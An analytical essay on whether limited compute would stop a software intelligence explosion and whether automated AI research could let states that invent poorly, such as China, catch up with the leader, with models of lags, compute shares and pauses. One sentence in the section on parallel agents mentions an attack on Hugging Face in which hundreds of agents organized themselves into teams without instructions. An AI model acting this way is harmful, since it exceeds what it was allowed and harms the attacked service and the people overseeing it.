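In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues against the objection that limited compute would hold back AI progress even with many more researchers. Sceptics had borrowed elasticities from other parts of the economy, such as an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make AI progress only about five times faster, which Davidson finds implausible. He adds that factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and that the borrowed estimates describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed estimates, but Davidson's own range, roughly 0.83 to 1, is not measured either and comes from his judgement of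 how much abundant labour could achieve.

His reply about smaller experiments has some support. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, as with scaling laws. But a laboratory that learns to test ideas at a thousandth of the frontier's size gains only a one-time factor of 1,000. Compute would still eventually limit progress unless the AI researchers kept finding ways to make experiments even smaller. Small experiments can also understate an idea's value. Most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, appeared only in large models.

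AI researchers could also save compute by choosing experiments better, writing fewer bugs and stopping failing runs early. These savings are also limited, because a laboratory can't save more compute than it wastes. Better ideas might help more. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about the quality of researchers, which an elasticity based on headcounts doesn't measure.

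Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute as before, the same chips can train twice as many such models, so the number of experiments grows with the number of researchers. This defeats the objection if researchers can keep learning from models at a fixed level of ability. If they need models close to the frontier, the gain disappears, because the same algorithms also let the laboratory build a more capable frontier model, and the experiments then need more capable models too.

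Davidson argues that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. If researchers' ideas had produced that progress, it would be strong evidence that researchers can substitute for experiments. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress came from running transformers at ever larger scale, which software alone could not continue.

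He adds that a shortage of compute would stop AI from improving only if it blocked every route to better AI, and some routes need little compute. OpenAI almost tripled one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without retraining the model, by changing how the surrounding software handled its memory. Nobody knows how many gains of that kind remain.

Davidson concludes that limited compute would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. If labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, research output rises 10-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, and 32-fold when it is 1. If labour grows 100,000-fold, output rises about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. In 2025 he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

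### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough, rather than trying to choose an elasticity. In this loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They derive their threshold by multiplying the strengths of these links.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research effort has gone with about 1 percent more efficiency.
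2. Judging by how scores rise with compute, 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Each extra point therefore takes about 15 percent more research effort, which is the return the loop needs to sustain itself.

To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. The company's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If that gain compounded evenly over the 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, so Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

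The comparison could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean a return of only about 4 percent per point. But the return may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return would now be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

Limited compute could weaken the loop even if experiments were plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. AI researchers could then design excellent methods that would be useless until more chips arrived. A more hopeful reading of the history is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different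 ones.

Uneven progress could also produce a burst of rapid improvement that soon stalls. Suppose half of a laboratory's training compute goes on calculations that AI systems can make more efficient and half on calculations they cannot. Even if the AI systems eliminated the first half entirely, training would become only twice as efficient. Real laboratories could partly avoid these limits by using revenue from better AI to buy more chips, but the pace would depend on how quickly chip production and power supply could expand.

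*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work they do per unit of compute. Most models combine the two, but an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. With Tadepalli's central value for how far one research task can replace another, a laboratory whose AI systems can do half of the tasks gets at most six times its human-only output, however efficient those systems become, because people still have to do the rest. If AI systems instead learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to be spread across more tasks.

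Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has made AI systems about 2.1 times more efficient, barely above the doubling that an acceleration requires. Capability exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin. In 200,000 simulations that allowed for errors in the data, efficiency and capability both met their thresholds 49 percent of the time, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The inputs are too uncertain, especially the rate at which efficiency improves, where the estimates used range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

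This model estimates whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough, but not whether that workforce could run the experiments needed to test its ideas. Adding a limit on experiments would probably lower the 49 percent figure. The capability estimate may also be too high, because it uses METR's time horizons to infer which tasks AI systems can do, as if only length made a task hard. A system that can finish a 20-hour programming job may still be bad at the ten-minute task of deciding which question to study.

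### Do parallel agents add ability or only speed?

Forecasts of an explosion also depend on how much each additional AI researcher contributes. Naam argued in October 2026 that running more agents in parallel mainly gets work done sooner and does much less to help them solve harder problems. He contrasts this with the forecasts' assumptions. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes progress about 2.6 times faster. With many agents, small differences in these assumptions lead to very large differences in the forecasts.

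| Assumed relationship | Agents needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (power of 1.4) | 1.6 times as many | about 400,000 |
| Proportional | 2 times | 10,000 |
| Power of 0.5 | 4 times | 100 |
| Power of 0.2 | 32 times | 6 |
| Power of 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2.5 |

Naam thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents show weaker returns than any row of the table. At best, each tenfold increase in agents added the same amount to performance on hard problems. In some results, the gains kept shrinking or stopped. He thinks such returns couldn't sustain an explosion if each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

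If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, at least one of 10,000 independent agents will almost certainly solve it, but if the chance is one in a billion, all of them will almost certainly fail. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies helps less than adding independent agents would.

Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like. He compares the measured curves with the forecasts at 100 agents and then extends the comparison to a billion agents, where he is as far beyond the evidence as the forecasters he criticizes.

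The best objection to his argument is that earlier results may be a poor guide to agents trained to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, thinks earlier attempts relied too much on human-designed structures. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents organized themselves into teams without instructions. Training has made extra compute more useful before. Letting a model reason for longer helped far more once OpenAI had trained o1 to do it. Even so, Understanding AI expects larger swarms to help only up to a point and warns that they may be prone to groupthink.

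OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took about 10,000 agents, but a single run cannot show whether using that many added speed or ability. A group of 1,000 agents might have found the same proof more slowly, or might never have found it.

Some steps in AI research also have to wait for others. Chan and colleagues point out that a large training run can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers does not make it finish sooner. Epoch AI describes a model with a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. In that model, an explosion depends partly on how quickly new technology raises the ceiling. Better-coordinated agents and faster training methods would both raise it.

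### An experiment with different compute budgets

Past spending is a poor guide to the elasticity because prices, staff numbers and training runs all changed together. A laboratory could learn more by varying labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, and one version might work like this:

1. Several teams of equally skilled researchers get the same goal, such as cutting the compute needed to train a model to a given loss.
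2. A lottery gives some teams ten times as many AI agents, some ten times as much compute for experiments, some both, and some neither.
3. After a few months, the laboratory uses each team's best method to train a model far larger than any the team could test, and measures the compute-equivalent gain.

If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour would multiply research output by about 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2. A trial with enough teams could detect that difference. Repeating the trial with a final model 100 times larger would show which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is closer to the truth. Raw compute would be the right measure if the teams needed about as much experimental compute as before to find methods that worked, while needing 100 times as much would favour counting the number of frontier-sized experiments instead.

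The large final runs would make this test expensive, and few organizations have enough chips to do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who divide real budgets between researchers and compute.

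A trial lasting a few months would be too short to test Davidson's argument that laboratories would eventually reorganize their research around abundant labour and depend less on compute. It would also measure only improvements that the teams can score, so it could not show how much compute a search for continual learning would take.

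## Would automated research erase a disadvantage in invention?

Some states copy technology well but invent little. Automated research might help them more than anyone else, because they could run AI researchers instead of waiting for their universities and companies to become more inventive. It might also leave them further behind, because the leading countries will probably have the best AI researchers first. Either effect would matter mainly for reaching AGI and going beyond it.

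### Why the handicap might disappear

People tend to invent more where they can contradict their superiors, change employers and work with talented foreigners. AI systems that do research need no free press, open universities or visas. Once a laboratory has one good AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a good physics department may take a country a generation to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do all AI research, even today's efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

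A planner could imitate decentralization. A ministry with 10,000 automated researchers could divide them into 100 teams, give each team a different theory of how machines should learn, and keep the teams from reading each other's work for six months. The teams would still need different ideas to start from, and copies of one model might all produce the same few.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's ASI-Evolve system changes the design of an AI model, tests the result and uses what it learns to choose the next change. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, the system's improvement to one component raised a test score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human's improvement. But Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that the purpose and core ideas "are always proposed by humans", and a state that invents poorly is short of those ideas.

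### Why the leader might pull further ahead

Companies use their best AI research systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's staff already work with an internal model, and the company keeps secret much of what is speeding up its research. Withholding a model also prevents followers from distilling it. Published estimates of the lag compare released models, so they can understate the real lag. If leaders used each model for three months before releasing it, a follower that appeared four months behind would be seven months behind.

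Companies that withhold models give up revenue that would buy more chips. A government project would have less need to sell anything. If the leading country nationalized its AI effort, followers might therefore find it harder to copy than they do now.

A head start may also become more valuable with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period and spends about 15 of them on the first half of the capability scale, because research speeds up as AI improves. By the model's formulas, a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by about 6 percent of the scale at the start and about 70 percent when the leader finished. Gan's inputs are assumptions, but the model shows how a gap in ability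 can grow rapidly while the lag in months stays constant.

Officials would still have to decide what the automated researchers work on and what to do with the results. Frey describes Chinese officials pursuing higher patent counts and getting many low-value filings. A ministry that judged automated researchers by patent counts could likewise get many patents without getting a new machine learning method.

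Frey also imagines a language model trained in 1633, which would describe the Earth as the centre of the universe. An AI system that learns from experiments need not repeat the consensus in its training text. But in 1633 the better theory already existed, and the authorities rejected it when they tried Galileo. A modern ministry could make a milder version of that mistake by rejecting its AI researchers' finding that a robot programme it had promised to the leadership was a dead end. Most results in AI research have no political meaning, so a government that censors history may have little trouble accepting an unwelcome test score, though it may find it harder to close a prestigious institute.

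The leader could become less inventive too. Frey argues that American industry has grown more concentrated since the 1990s, and that noncompete clauses discourage scientists and engineers from founding rival firms. A follower's disadvantage would then shrink even if its own institutions stayed the same.

### An illustration of what a lag costs

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It measures research effort by the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a country can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, which gives this formula:

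leader's effort / follower's effort = g^(lag/12) × (leader's compute / follower's compute)

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and the lag is in months. If efficiency triples each year, a follower four months behind has algorithms that are less efficient by a factor of 3^(4/12), or about 1.4. If the follower also has half the leader's compute, its combined disadvantage is a factor of about 2.9, and with a tenth of the compute it is about 14.

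| Follower's compute | No lag | Four months, threefold growth a year | Four months, doubling every 4.5 months | Four months, at ten times the threefold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 39 |
| Half | 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 78 |
| A tenth | 10 | 14 | 19 | 390 |

Chan and colleagues use the 4.5-month doubling time in their own calculation. In the last column, AI research is ten times faster, so four months bring as much progress as 40 months do at the threefold rate. At ordinary rates, a follower with a tenth of the compute loses far more from its shortage of chips than from its lag, but in a rapid acceleration the lag becomes the larger problem.

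The growth rates describe training efficiency, and the cost of running AI systems may be falling faster. The formula also treats a better researcher as equal to a larger number of worse ones, but Chan and colleagues caution that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If only the leader's AI researchers could form new concepts, the follower could not make up the difference by running more copies of its own.

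However, a disadvantage in research effort does not necessarily slow progress proportionally. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If research effort worked the same way, a follower with one-fourteenth of the leader's effort would advance at a little over a quarter of the leader's pace.

### When followers close in

Strongly diminishing returns would help a follower that started late. Suppose two countries with equal compute have automated all AI research, and efficiency first doubles in 7.6 months, a rate equivalent to tripling each year. If r, the returns to research, is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The fourth takes about five years, and by then a country with a four-month lead is only about 5 percent more efficient than the follower. If r is 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the fourth doubling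 takes less than three months, and the same lead makes the country about 2.5 times as efficient as the follower.

Diminishing returns do not make up for a shortage of chips. When r is 0.5, efficiency rises each month by a steady amount proportional to compute. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's compute and copied nothing would gradually approach a tenth of the leader's efficiency also.

Open-weight models can shorten the lag but not close the gap in compute. If the leader immediately released the weights of its best AI researcher, a follower with a tenth of the compute would reduce its disadvantage from about 14 to 10. Stealing the model would have the same immediate effect. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that China could steal the leading laboratories' algorithms as well as their model weights, though he based this on their weak security, not on a known theft. The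 algorithms might be more useful in the long run, because they would help the thief train a successor. In Gan's scenario, a follower that has just caught up does its own research at only about 13 percent of the leader's full pace, so a thief in that position would soon fall behind again.

A pause by the leader gives a follower more lasting help. But the follower needs more time to catch up than the leader's lead in months, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead. Each month the follower copies about 13 percent of the remaining gap and adds 3.4 units through its own research. At first it gains almost 17 units a month, which would close the gap in six months, but its progress slows and it takes 12 months. The table applies Gan's simplest formula to variations on this example.

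| Change to the example | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Copying is half as fast | 16 |
| No copying | 30 |
| Own research is twice as productive | 8 |
| Own research is ten times as productive | 2.5 |
| Own research is ten times as productive, with no copying | 3 |

A follower whose own research became ten times as productive would hardly need to copy the leader, but these catch-up times apply only if the leader has stopped. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main scenario, the leader could advance that fast with less than 1 percent of its compute, compared with the 50 percent it uses for capability research at full speed.

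Chips also continue to arrive during a pause. If both countries paused for two years and the follower then broke the agreement, it would need less than six months to catch up, instead of 12. If it had the leader's compute from the start, it would need 4.4 months. All these times depend on scenario targets of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project. In the model, those targets imply that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's early progress, but nobody has measured that share.

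### Which countries have the compute

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. An older measure, of large chip clusters in May 2025, puts the American share at about three quarters and China's at 15 percent. The United States therefore has roughly five to seven times as much compute as China. With a four-month lag and threefold yearly growth, China would have about a seventh to a tenth of the American research effort.

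These figures show where chips are, but their users may be elsewhere. Even Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

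A country's leading laboratory also has only part of the country's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or an average of 7 to 10 percent each. A Chinese project that pooled every AI chip in the country might have had about as much compute as one of these companies. Its disadvantage against that company would have been closer to 1.4 than to 10.

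The project would have severely disrupted Chinese AI by taking chips from every other Chinese laboratory and from everyone who uses AI in China. The comparison has probably become less favourable since then, because the world's new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year while Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold. The United States could also respond by pooling its own chips.

### What China plans

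China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, directs the country to "explore pathways" toward AGI through AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating systems. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so its term for AGI no longer simply means general-purpose AI. But the plan's executive summary omits AGI, and Qian judges that Beijing is curious about AGI but not committed to it. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor, briefed a Politburo study session led by Xi Jinping. Zheng sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, and three months after the briefing he told a conference that AI systems should use the results of their actions to refine their own behaviour. None of this is an official plan to make up for weak invention with automated research.

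Many Chinese researchers want AI to improve itself through contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. A model learns to handle language and images and to predict what will happen in the world.
2. It controls a body and tries to solve a physical problem.
3. The outcome becomes a reinforcement signal that changes the model, and the cycle repeats.

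Local governments have paid for centres where hundreds of robots practise tasks and collect data. Qian suspects a shortage of chips makes this approach more attractive in China, since it draws on the country's strength in manufacturing. This approach could produce knowledge that a laboratory working only with software would miss. But a robot takes time to pick up a cup, and a factory has to build each additional robot, so this loop would probably run more slowly than one that needs only chips.

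Chinese companies are also pursuing the faster, software-based loop, though they seldom call it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code, about the share Anthropic reported for May. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company says M2.7 handles 30 to 50 percent of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, while people make the critical decisions. In one experiment, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds changing another model's code and testing the result, and raised that model's score on MiniMax's own coding tests by 30 percent. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claims that its system discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. That count is weak evidence of invention unless other laboratories find some of the architectures worth using.

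In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a progression from systems that carry out improvements designed by people to systems that refine their own methods of improvement. The researchers gave no dates, but they expect software engineering to be easier than robotics or scientific discovery, which suggests that robots are a difficult place to start. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers acknowledge the need for human supervision and possibly enormous amounts of compute.

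Zhipu plans to spend about 60 percent of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next model and a "fully self-training system". That is up to $3 billion, slightly less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a month.

### What would have to be true

For a weakness in invention to stop holding a state back from the lead, all of these conditions would have to hold:

- **Original ideas.** AI researchers can frame questions and form new concepts, as well as test ideas that people give them.
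- **Access.** The state can build, copy or steal AI researchers nearly as good as the leader's before the leader has moved far ahead.
- **Compute.** It has enough chips to run them and test their ideas on a scale close to the leader's.
- **A lead that does not grow.** Returns to research diminish quickly, or the leader slows down.
- **Tolerant officials.** The people in charge fund competing approaches, accept many failures and act on results they dislike.

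China may come close to having the access it needs to the best models if leading developers keep releasing them, but it lacks the compute unless it pools its chips and the United States does not. A rich country that could buy chips freely but had few inventive scientists would have the opposite problem.

Some of the conditions also conflict. AI researchers that could produce original ideas would help the leader too, and their discoveries could keep returns high enough for its lead to grow. The leader would then have more reason to withhold them.

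Reaching AGI after someone else would be easier than reaching it first. The state could wait longer for access and would not need to match the leader's compute, as long as it had enough to build the system. If it could copy the missing idea, it would not need AI researchers capable of finding it.
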